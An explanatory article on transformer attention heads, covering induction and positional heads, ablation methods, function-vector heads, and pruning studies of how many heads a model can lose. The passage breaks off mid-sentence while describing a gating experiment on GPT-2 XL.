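# When and why transformer attention heads become specialized or redundant

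## What an attention head does, and what specialized and redundant mean

An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately. Only the heads in the attention layers move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. The five models in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) have 3 to 10 billion parameters and between 208 and 1,024 heads.

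Some heads do a job that a person can describe, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed it. Researchers can delete many other heads with almost no effect on the model's performance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace both findings to 2019 studies by Michel and colleagues and by Voita and colleagues. The two findings are in tension, and reconciling them depends on exactly what a head computes and what it means to remove one.

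### The computation inside a head

Write $x_i$ for the vector at token position $i$. It has $d$ entries, 768 in GPT-2 small. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

Each of these has $d_h$ entries, usually $d$ divided by the number of heads in the layer, so 64 in GPT-2 small. The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

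$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

For each $i$ the weights are positive and add up to 1. Together they form the head's attention pattern, and to say that a head "attends" from position $i$ to position $j$ means only that $A_{ij}$ is large. In the last step the head averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, which brings it back to $d$ entries:

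$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Textbooks usually present the end of this process differently. They lay the averaged value vectors of all the heads side by side and multiply the long row by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the two descriptions are the same: cut the large matrix into one block per head, and the product becomes a sum with one term per head. With $H$ heads, the layer changes the vector at position $i$ to

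$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{(h)}$$

The running vector $x_i$ is the residual stream. Feed-forward layers add their outputs to it in the same way, so at any depth it is an exact sum: the starting vector for the token and its position, plus the output of every earlier component. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, takes this sum as the starting point for charting which heads can influence which others. A head "writes" to the stream when it adds its term, and a later head "reads" the term when its own matrices pick up those directions. The sum also makes it easy to take one head out, since a researcher has only to drop or replace one term. What happens next is less simple, because every later layer works on the altered stream. (Layers also rescale the stream before they read it, so the size of one term slightly affects how much the others count.)

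### Where a head attends and what it writes

A head's four matrices work in two pairs. When the query and key are written out in the formula for the score, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only as the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$. Likewise, $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear in the formula for the output only as $W_V W_O$. Elhage and colleagues named these products the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what it writes once it attends there.

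One head in their small one-layer models shows how separate the QK and OV circuits are. It raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit turns "keep" into a higher score for both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no access to the word attending to "keep", so the head must also raise the probability of the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

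A head's behavior depends on its weight matrices only through the query-key and value-output products, so the individual matrices can mislead. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) shows that multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and $W_K$ by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged. $W_V$ and $W_O$ can be changed in a similar way without affecting the head's output. Some position encodings restrict which changes are possible but still allow some. Two heads can therefore have matrices that look unrelated entry by entry and still do identical work, so anyone searching a model for duplicates has to compare the products.

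### Why no head starts with a job

Swapping all four matrices of head 3 with those of head 7 in the same layer doesn't change the function the layer computes, because it only reorders the terms of a sum. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so each layer has 12! (about 479 million) equivalent orderings. Heads in different layers can't be swapped like this, because later heads use the output of earlier ones. In many recent models, groups of heads share key and value matrices to save memory. *LEMON* (2026) specifies that heads in these models can be swapped only within a sharing group.

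Any division of labor among a trained model's heads, such as one head copying and another handling grammar, comes from training. The heads all have the same equations and sizes, and their weights start as random numbers. Wang measured how closely the directions that one head writes line up with the directions that a later head reads. In models with random weights, the alignment was at chance level for nearly all pairs of heads.

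*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, a 2025 paper on the symmetries of these networks, observes that one head can also be split into weighted copies without changing the layer's function, because the layer sums its heads' outputs. A head with output $o$ can be replaced by two heads with outputs $\alpha o$ and $(1-\alpha)o$, for any number $\alpha$. The same computation can occupy one head or several, so the number of heads is a poor measure of how much a layer does.

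### Three ways to remove a head

Ablation means replacing a component's output during a run and observing what changes. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another, randomly chosen text.

The choice of replacement matters because a replacement can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024) distinguish in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Given a prompt that introduces Mary and John and breaks off just as Mary is handing someone an apple, GPT-2 small continues with "John". Suppose that some head carries that name forward. Replacing its output with its output from a sentence about Alice removes the name John, which Li and Janson call deletion. It also introduces the name Alice, so later layers work with false information, an effect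 they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion measures what the head contributed.

To separate the two, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least, reasoning that any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing. On sentences of the Mary-and-John type, the minimum for the median component of GPT-2 small was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% under resample ablation and 33.0% under mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from the choice of replacement. Zero is an especially arbitrary value for a head whose output always contains a large constant that later layers rely on, because removing the constant does harm even if the head passes on no information about the text. The average can be a value that never occurs in the model. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) cites two neurons whose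 joint values lie on a circle, so that their average is the center, which they never reach on any input.

Whether a head is removable therefore depends on what replaces its output, which texts it is tested on, and how performance is measured. From here on, a removable head is one whose ablation barely changes the chosen measure, whatever the reason.

### Three tests of specialization

People can mean three different things when they say that a head has a job. They may mean that its attention pattern is recognizable, for instance that it always attends to the previous token. They may mean that its output is recognizable, which you can check by multiplying the output by the model's final matrix (which turns the residual stream into scores for each word) and seeing which words the head promotes. Or they may mean that ablating the head damages a particular ability.

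Lietzow and colleagues ran all three tests on the same heads and got different results. They showed vision-language models, which take images as well as text, a picture of a blue strawberry and asked what color a strawberry usually is. They copied head outputs between runs with different questions and found that 2.5 to 4.8% of heads swayed the choice between "red" from memory and "blue" from the picture. Ablating the heads that promoted the answer from memory flipped the model's answer in 68 to 96% of cases.

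In two of the three model families, these heads could be identified by their attention patterns, because they shifted attention between image and text depending on the question. In the third, PaliGemma, the pattern hardly changed. The heads kept at least half of their attention on the image whatever the question, yet ablating them flipped 96% of answers in the smaller PaliGemma and 89% in the larger. Even fewer of the heads could be identified from what they write. A few in late layers visibly promoted color words, but most of the others were necessary even though they wrote nothing recognizable as an answer. Conversely, Kadem and Zheng recount that some heads with very strong attention patterns turned out to be dispensable in the 2019 ablation studies.

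For most purposes, causal effect is the test that matters, but a head isn't specialized just because removing it harms a task. Removing a head that every task needs will harm whichever task is tested. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks in five language models, then ablated each set and tested all six tasks. Removing a task's own set lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set, or 5.4 points more with a different selection method. The sets consisted largely of feed-forward blocks, so this result doesn't establish how specialized the heads themselves are. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, three heads were among the 17 components that all six tasks shared, and two of these attended to the relevant words of the prompt whatever the task was. Such heads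 are important but not specialized. To be specialized, a head must have a job that can be described, and removing the head must harm that job more than it harms others.

### Duplicate, idle and backup heads

A head can be removable because it is idle (it writes almost nothing), a duplicate (it repeats another head's work), or a backup (its contribution rises when another head is removed). Ablating heads one at a time does not distinguish these cases, as a small invented example shows.

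Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever the residual stream contains at least 1.5 units in a certain direction, and two identical heads, A and B, each write 2 units in that direction. Zero-ablating either head leaves 2 of the 4 units, which is still enough. A researcher who ablates one head at a time and records whether the answer is right will therefore list both heads as removable. But ablating both leaves 0 units, and the model fails. The table compares this pair with a backup pair and a pair in which B is idle.

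| Pair | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are duplicates | 2 + 2 = 4, right | 2, right | 2, right | 0, wrong |
| B is a backup for A | 2 + 0 = 2, right | 2, right | 2, right | 0, wrong |
| B is idle | 2 + 0 = 2, right | 0, wrong | 2, right | 0, wrong |

Duplicates and backups give the same row of right and wrong answers but different totals. The total drops from 4 to 2 when one duplicate is removed, but stays at 2 when a backup replaces a removed head. Duplicates can be in the same layer, but a backup must be in a later layer than the head it replaces, because heads in the same layer all read the stream before any of them writes to it. The example also shows how mean ablation can go wrong. If the researcher averages over test prompts on which both heads always write 2, the average is 2, and replacing each head's output with that average changes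 nothing.

Mueller connects this to a puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks arrive together, and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that takes away one rock at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and duplicate heads are an instance of it. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would otherwise have broken the bottle, they call it preemption, which corresponds to a backup head. The remedy is to remove heads in sets, but the number of sets grows quickly with their size. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. As a compromise, Mueller suggests adding heads to the set step by step.

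He also gives a reason not to make too much of the puzzle. Effects in neural networks usually add up, so removing one of several parallel causes still has some effect. In 2024 he knew of no group of components in a large language model that was overdetermined in the strict sense. The strawberry experiment fits his caution. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, 21 heads together promoted the answer from memory. Of the answers that flipped when Lietzow and colleagues ablated all 21, 85.5% did not flip when they ablated any single head. Yet single ablations still lowered the score margin of the original answer. The margin showed contributions that a yes-or-no measure missed, just as the totals in the table show what the verdicts miss. Not every model had this much redundancy. In the smaller PaliGemma, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

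Wang's results on GPT-2 small suggest redundancy on a larger scale. He sorted the heads into five groups using only the weights. One group of 30 included all five of the model's induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fixing those five at their average output destroyed 60.8% of the model's ability to copy from earlier in the prompt. Fixing all 30 destroyed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of the same size and the same spread over layers. The other 25 heads had almost no effect individually. But they must support some way of copying that does not depend on the five induction heads, because fixing them as well destroyed much more of the ability. These totals don't show whether the intact model also copies this way or does so only after the five are fixed.

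Whether a head can be removed may depend largely on which other heads are available. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) attached an adjustable gate to every head in four Llama 3 models and used an optimizer to open or close the gates to suit a task, repeating this ten times from different random starts. Different runs found different sets of heads that could each do the task. Across tasks, 84.0% of heads helped or hindered in at least one run. For syntax and common-sense questions, fewer than 5% of heads in most models helped in every run, though for mathematics the share was between 18 and 38%.

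Researchers have interpreted such findings in three ways. Some think most heads are surplus, so a model could do without many of them at once. Others think removable heads compensate for one another, so removals that are harmless one at a time cause a serious loss when combined. A third view is that the head is the wrong unit to study, because one function may be spread over several heads and one head may serve several functions. These views differ on what makes heads differ, when in training they come to differ, and whether the same heads appear in another training run or a larger model. They also lead to different advice for finding, and perhaps switching off, the mechanism behind a dangerous behavior.

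## Heads with a known job: positional and induction heads

Most of the evidence for treating single heads as meaningful units comes from induction heads and heads that attend by position. Researchers can describe what these heads compute and predict what a model loses without them. In small models, they can trace the computation down to individual weights.

### Heads that attend by position

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied the 48 heads in a translation model's encoder, the half that reads the English sentence. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was the token just before or after the current one. The criterion doesn't require attention to be concentrated, but in every positional head the largest weight averaged more than 0.8.

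Voita and colleagues also looked for syntactic heads, which attend from a word to a grammatically related word. Related words often stand at a fixed distance from each other, so they compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at the most common distance. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head attended from verb to subject with 77% accuracy, against 45% for the rule. From adjective to noun, the best head reached 81% and the rule 80%, so a purely positional head could have done about as well. When they pruned heads from the encoder, the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed.

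A translation encoder can attend to the whole sentence, but a model like GPT-2 can use only earlier tokens, so its positional heads attend backward, typically to the token just before. These previous-token heads write information about each token into the residual stream at the next position. Induction heads depend on this information, which is of little use on its own.

### The induction circuit, step by step

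*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's score as the next token (copying). For example, suppose a text contains "Mrs Potter", where "Mrs" is one token (A) and "Potter" is another (B). When the text reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends to "Potter" and raises its score as the next token.

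1. At B, a previous-token head in an early layer attends to A and writes "preceded by A" into the residual stream.
2. At the second A, the query of an induction head in a later layer encodes "the current token is A". Its keys pick up what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each position encodes which token came before.
3. The query matches the key at B, and the head attends there.
4. The head's OV circuit copies B, which raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

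The same steps work for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers, small enough that the circuit is visible in its weights. In the first layer's QK circuit, the large entries are just off the diagonal of a position-by-position table, so each position attends to the one before. The second layer's QK circuit matches the current token with the token that the first head retrieved.

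The circuit needs two layers because the vector at B initially holds only B and its position. A head in an earlier layer must write A into that vector before a head at the second A can find a match there.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer must grow with the length of the sequence to do this task. Suppose Alice knows $k$ bits and Bob wants one of them. They build a sequence that alternates Bob's symbols with Alice's bits and ends in a question mark. Bob puts another question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros elsewhere, so the correct induction output at the end is that bit. In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the sequence, and the terms from Alice's positions don't depend on Bob's choice. Alice can therefore send Bob one average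 and one total weight per head. This takes about $mp$ bits per head if the vectors have $m$ entries of $p$ bits each, or about $hmp$ bits for $h$ heads. She doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so no message shorter than $k$ bits can always work, and $hmp$ must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. With two layers, the number of heads and the vector size can stay fixed, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the length.

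The theorem doesn't rule out induction by a wide single layer on short texts. For one layer of GPT-2 small, $hmp$ is already about 147,000 at 16-bit precision. But training doesn't seem to find such solutions, since Olsson and colleagues saw no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models. They then changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at position $j$ with the key at position $j-1$, in a proportion learned during training. The mixed key contains the information about the previous token that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models with this change showed the sharp improvement in using context that ordinary ones lack.

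A second circuit can produce the same behavior. In GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream, Olsson and colleagues found signs of an earlier head that attends from the current token to its previous copies and retrieves their position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Two heads can therefore both meet the definition of an induction head but belong to different circuits.

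### Scoring heads for induction

The usual test presents $s$ random tokens and then the same $s$ tokens again. Nothing but the repetition can predict the second half. Position $s+i$ holds the same token as position $i$, so an induction head should attend from there to position $i+1$. Its induction score, or prefix-matching score, is the average attention it pays to those targets:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

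In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978, where a random head would score about 0.011. The cutoff for calling a head an induction head varies, so counts from different papers are not comparable. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head above 0.3, while *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) takes the top 2% of each model's heads, whatever their scores.

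The score measures only attention, so a head can score highly without copying the token it attends to. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, examined the ten highest-scoring heads in each of two models. In an ordinary model, two of the ten suppressed the correct token instead of promoting it, compared with six of the ten in a model whose training gave it little reason to copy.

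Ablation is the more demanding test, and removing one head at a time gives mixed results. *Reading Without a Reader* compares zero-ablating the top induction head with doing the same to each of 24 random heads. Ablating the top head had a clearly larger effect in the 125-million-parameter OPT model and in two Pythia models (open models from the research group EleutherAI), but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. Duplicate or backup heads may hide the effect of removing one head, so the next step is to remove induction heads together.

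### Removing induction heads as a group

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, combines three steps and applies them to models from 51 million to 7 billion parameters. The first step ranks heads by how varied their outputs are. Xu collects a head's output at the last position of many texts in a matrix, takes its singular values $\sigma_i$, and computes

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

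A head that writes in the same direction whatever the text has a value near 1, and a head whose output varies in many directions has a higher value. Xu ranks heads by the sum of these values over training. The ranking can be used to find heads that respond to content, but not to distinguish their jobs. In Pythia 410M, only 3 of the 11 heads that Xu later counted as induction heads were in the top 30.

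The second step therefore screens every head for a particular attention pattern. A head's selectivity is its attention to the target position divided by a baseline for other positions, and Xu requires a ratio of at least 50 for induction heads and 100 for previous-token heads. The paper's formula sets the baseline at $1/(T-k)$, for $T$ tokens and $k$ targets, which would limit the ratio to 255 on the 256-token test sequences. But Xu reports 681 for one induction head and 27,776 for a previous-token head, so the divisor must be the attention that other positions actually receive. Because a tiny divisor can make the ratio enormous, a head with a ratio of 27,776 isn't necessarily a hundred times better at its job than one with 277.

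In the third step, Xu zero-ablates all the selected heads at once and compares the result with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers, since removing any few heads from an important layer might do harm. Each of the 2,000 test sequences contains a random pair A B once and ends with A. The table gives the share of sequences for which the model's top prediction was B. OLMo and OLMoE are open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and OLMoE uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

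| Model | Heads removed | Intact | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Removing three or four heads out of 128 or 256 nearly eliminated the ability in all three models. But even the intact models rarely succeeded, probably because a single earlier pair of random tokens is weak evidence that the pair will recur. OLMo fell from 20 correct sequences to 1. In OLMoE, removing random heads did almost three quarters as much damage as removing the selected ones, which Xu attributes to other heads in those layers with related jobs. A GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters started out more accurate. Removing its six top-ranked heads, three of them induction heads, cut its accuracy from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing random heads cut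 it to 10.6%.

Pythia 1B produced an anomaly that Xu could not explain. With a looser cutoff of 10, the screen selected 11 heads, and removing them brought accuracy to zero. But removing one random set of the same size from the same layers raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Removing eight other random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, with an average of 8.02%. Xu tried ablating the heads most likely to be responsible on their own, and also leaving them out of the random set, but neither test explained the jump. Accuracy was higher after removing any of the nine random sets than after removing the selected heads, so the main result holds. But the model is evidently capable of far more induction than it normally shows, and a single random set, which is what each control in the table uses, is a poor control.

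Xu also removed the previous-token heads, eight or nine per model, and measured induction again. Accuracy fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.30% in OLMoE, as expected from the two-step circuit. The control figures are identical to those in the table, although the previous-token sets are at least twice as large, so they don't seem to come from controls matched to these sets. The result also complicates the idea of one job per head, because a researcher using ablation alone would label both groups "induction heads". Only their attention patterns show which heads do the matching and which supply the information to match.

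Xu also reports that 17 to 19% of heads do identifiable specialized work in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The method partly determines this figure, because Xu classified only the top-ranked 30 of 144 heads or 80 of 384, so the share could not have exceeded about 21%. Counting heads whose induction selectivity exceeds a noise level instead gave about 18% in two Pythia models, but between 4.7% and 27.3% in the three larger models.

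### Matching by rhyme

Induction heads in large models can match on more than identical tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhyming words. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so this can't be literal induction.

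To find out what the head matched, they split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognizable properties. In literal induction, the main pair would be "the current token is X" at the current position and "the token after X" at the attended one. In this head, the feature at the current position was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the feature at the attended position was a line break after an "ee" sound. Only the QK circuit differed from literal induction. The OV circuit still took a line break as input and promoted a line break as output.

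Luger and colleagues also found heads that match translated words, antonyms, or the first items of two lists. Induction heads in early layers mostly copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. The usual induction score is too low for the looser heads because it counts only identical tokens. Olsson and colleagues had seen similar behavior in a 13-billion-parameter model. One of its heads met the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens. The same head also matched categories in lines such as "June grape: 1", where the first word was a month or a color, the second was an animal or a fruit, and the number depended on the combination. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the correct category. These case studies examined attention and attribution, but did not include ablations to show how much the model relies on each head.

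### Induction heads and learning from examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of it in models of every size, a claim that loose matching made plausible. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without feed-forward layers, ablating induction heads removed almost all of this improvement. They did not ablate heads in their large models, and they rated their evidence there as medium and correlational.

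In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, where the prompt gives a few examples of a task. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model has to supply "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. There was evidence that induction heads contribute to this kind of learning too. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) recounts that Crosbie and Shutova removed a small share of the strongest induction heads, which cut the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

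*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) pointed to heads that carry a summary of the task a prompt demonstrates. Only some of them also behave like induction heads on random tokens. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then substitute this average for the head's output on a prompt whose example answers are shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the task. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer. Adding the averaged outputs of high-scoring heads to a model's residual stream can make it perform the task without useful examples.

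Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so an experiment that removes many induction heads also removes function-vector heads.

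They therefore repeated the ablations while sparing the top heads of the other type. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the top function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it substantially even when the top induction heads stayed. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models, so the two research groups had been measuring different abilities. In the 70-million-parameter model, both types of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, which helps explain why work on small models had favored induction heads.

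In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in three models of the 3-billion-parameter class. They also found that the importance of induction heads depends on how a model gets its depth. One of the three models had grown during training by duplicating its own layers, and another ran the same block of layers twice. Removing larger shares of the induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in these two than in the ordinary model, though function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads in all three.

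A head's job can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models and found that many eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. One conjecture is that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism; another is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and the second is hard to reconcile with the serious harm caused by removing purely function-vector heads.

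Şahin and colleagues came close to testing the stepping-stone idea directly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model but excluded from the loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the text, which was 31.7% of tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for a control that excluded the same number of tokens at random. Only one of its 128 heads ever had an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks that need more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the correct answer, it outperformed the ordinary model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads also still formed and mattered in this model.

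Few-shot learning therefore does not require a full set of strong induction heads, although the weak matching that remained could still have helped. On tokens that copying cannot predict, the improvement from the 50th token to the 500th did not differ significantly between the two models, so Olsson and colleagues' original measure mainly tracks copying.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* reduces the need for induction heads in another way, by giving 1.7-billion-parameter models a built-in copying module. These models copied better than ordinary ones but formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. The number of induction heads that form seems to depend on how much copying the heads have to do during training.

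## The case that most heads are surplus: evidence from pruning

Xu's screen found an identifiable function for fewer than one head in five. According to the surplus view, the model relies on a few specialized heads, and most of the others are spare capacity with no function to find. If so, researchers should be able to remove most heads at once without retraining the rest or harming any of the model's abilities. Most of the evidence comes from pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster.

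### Removing the lowest-ranked heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, pruned attention heads from two models. One translated English into French and had 16 heads in every attention layer. The other was BERT, a Google model with 144 heads, which they fine-tuned (trained further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (Michel et al., 2019) tested the effect of removing heads from an English-to-French translation model. When the encoder's 96 heads were zero-ablated one at a time, only 8 significantly changed the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing four of those eight raised the score. A second experiment kept only the best head in one layer at a time, which lowered the score little or not at all in most layers. But in the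 last encoder-decoder attention layer, which connects the French output to the English input, it lowered the score by 13.56 points from a baseline of 36.05.

To prune across the whole model they needed a ranking, because there are far too many combinations of heads to test. Suppose a dial $\xi_h$ multiplies the output of head $h$, so that 1 leaves the head intact and 0 removes it. The importance of the head is the average steepness of the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ (its prediction error) as the dial begins to turn:

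$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}\left|\,o^{(h)} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o^{(h)}}\right|$$

The second form, the head's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, follows from the chain rule. If the loss changed in a straight line between 1 and 0, the slope would equal the full effect of removing the head. The procedure then runs as follows:

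1. Run the model on sample texts, forward to get the loss and backward to get the slopes of all heads at once.
2. Average the absolute slopes over the texts, so that a head that helps on some texts and hurts on others doesn't score zero. Rescale the scores within each layer.
3. Zero out heads from the lowest score upward, a tenth of the total at a time, and measure performance after each step.

The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and BERT about 40%, with no noticeable harm. Beyond those points performance fell sharply. On other tasks the limit for BERT was as high as 60%.

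These figures fall short of the strong version of the surplus view, since most heads usually had to be kept. But the ranking uses a local slope for each head, measured with all the others present, so a better search might find larger sets of heads that can be removed together.

### Pruning while the model keeps training

In the same year, Voita and colleagues removed far more heads with a different method. They attached a gate $g_i$, a number between 0 and 1, to each of the 48 encoder heads in their translation model and trained the gates to close. Ideally, the training objective would penalize the number of open gates, which mathematicians call the $L_0$ norm. But this number jumps from one integer to the next, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Their solution was to make the gates random:

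1. Start from a fully trained model and multiply each head's output by its gate.
2. At every training step, draw each gate from a distribution with an adjustable parameter $\phi_i$. The draw gives a number in a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, and any number outside 0 to 1 moves to the nearer end. A gate therefore has some probability of being exactly 0, and this probability changes smoothly with $\phi_i$.
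3. Penalize the expected number of open gates. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, the objective is

$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{translation}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{48} \big(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\big)$$

4. Train the encoder's weights and the gates together. Each gate ends up almost always open or almost always closed, so the closed heads can go and the rest work as an ordinary model.

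Pruning 38 of the 48 heads left the English–Russian model within 0.15 BLEU of its original score. On film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. A model with 17 heads still had every type of head that Voita and colleagues identified, and the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be pruned. Together, these results are the best evidence for the view that a few heads are specialized and the rest are spare.

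However, the two 2019 experiments measured different things. Michel and colleagues froze the weights, so they measured how many heads the trained model could do without if it was not retrained. In the gate experiment, the encoder kept training as heads were removed, so the remaining heads could take over their functions. Positional heads, for example, also began to track syntax as the number of heads fell. Voita and colleagues had frozen the decoder to keep functions from moving there, but functions could still move between encoder heads or into the encoder's feed-forward layers. Their result therefore shows how few heads suffice after the model adapts, not how many were unused before.

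A rough comparison suggests that retraining greatly reduces the damage from pruning. When Michel and colleagues cut one type of self-attention in their model to 20% of its heads without retraining, BLEU fell from 36 to about 30. The gated encoder, which was retrained, kept 21% of its heads and lost 0.15 BLEU. The models and languages differ, so retraining may not explain the whole gap.

A model may also need more heads during training than afterwards. Voita and colleagues pruned their model from 144 heads to 26 across all three kinds of attention, which lowered BLEU from 29.6 to 28.90. A new model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached only 28.41.

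Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, went further, keeping only 10 of the 512 heads in a recent model, Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced the others with recurrent units, which carry forward a fixed-size summary of the text instead of attending to individual earlier tokens. After retraining, the hybrid achieved 95% of the original's average score on tasks that rely heavily on information in the prompt, and slightly more than 100% on tests of knowledge and common sense. This shows that recurrent units could replace the other 502 heads, but those heads may still have contributed to the original model's performance.

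### Larger removals with frozen weights

The surplus view therefore needs evidence from models that cannot adapt. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, provide the strongest so far. They froze GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, and gave each head $h$ an on-off gate that is open when $\sigma(\alpha_h) > 0.5$, where $\sigma$ squeezes the adjustable number $\alpha_h$ into the range from 0 to 1. They then minimized

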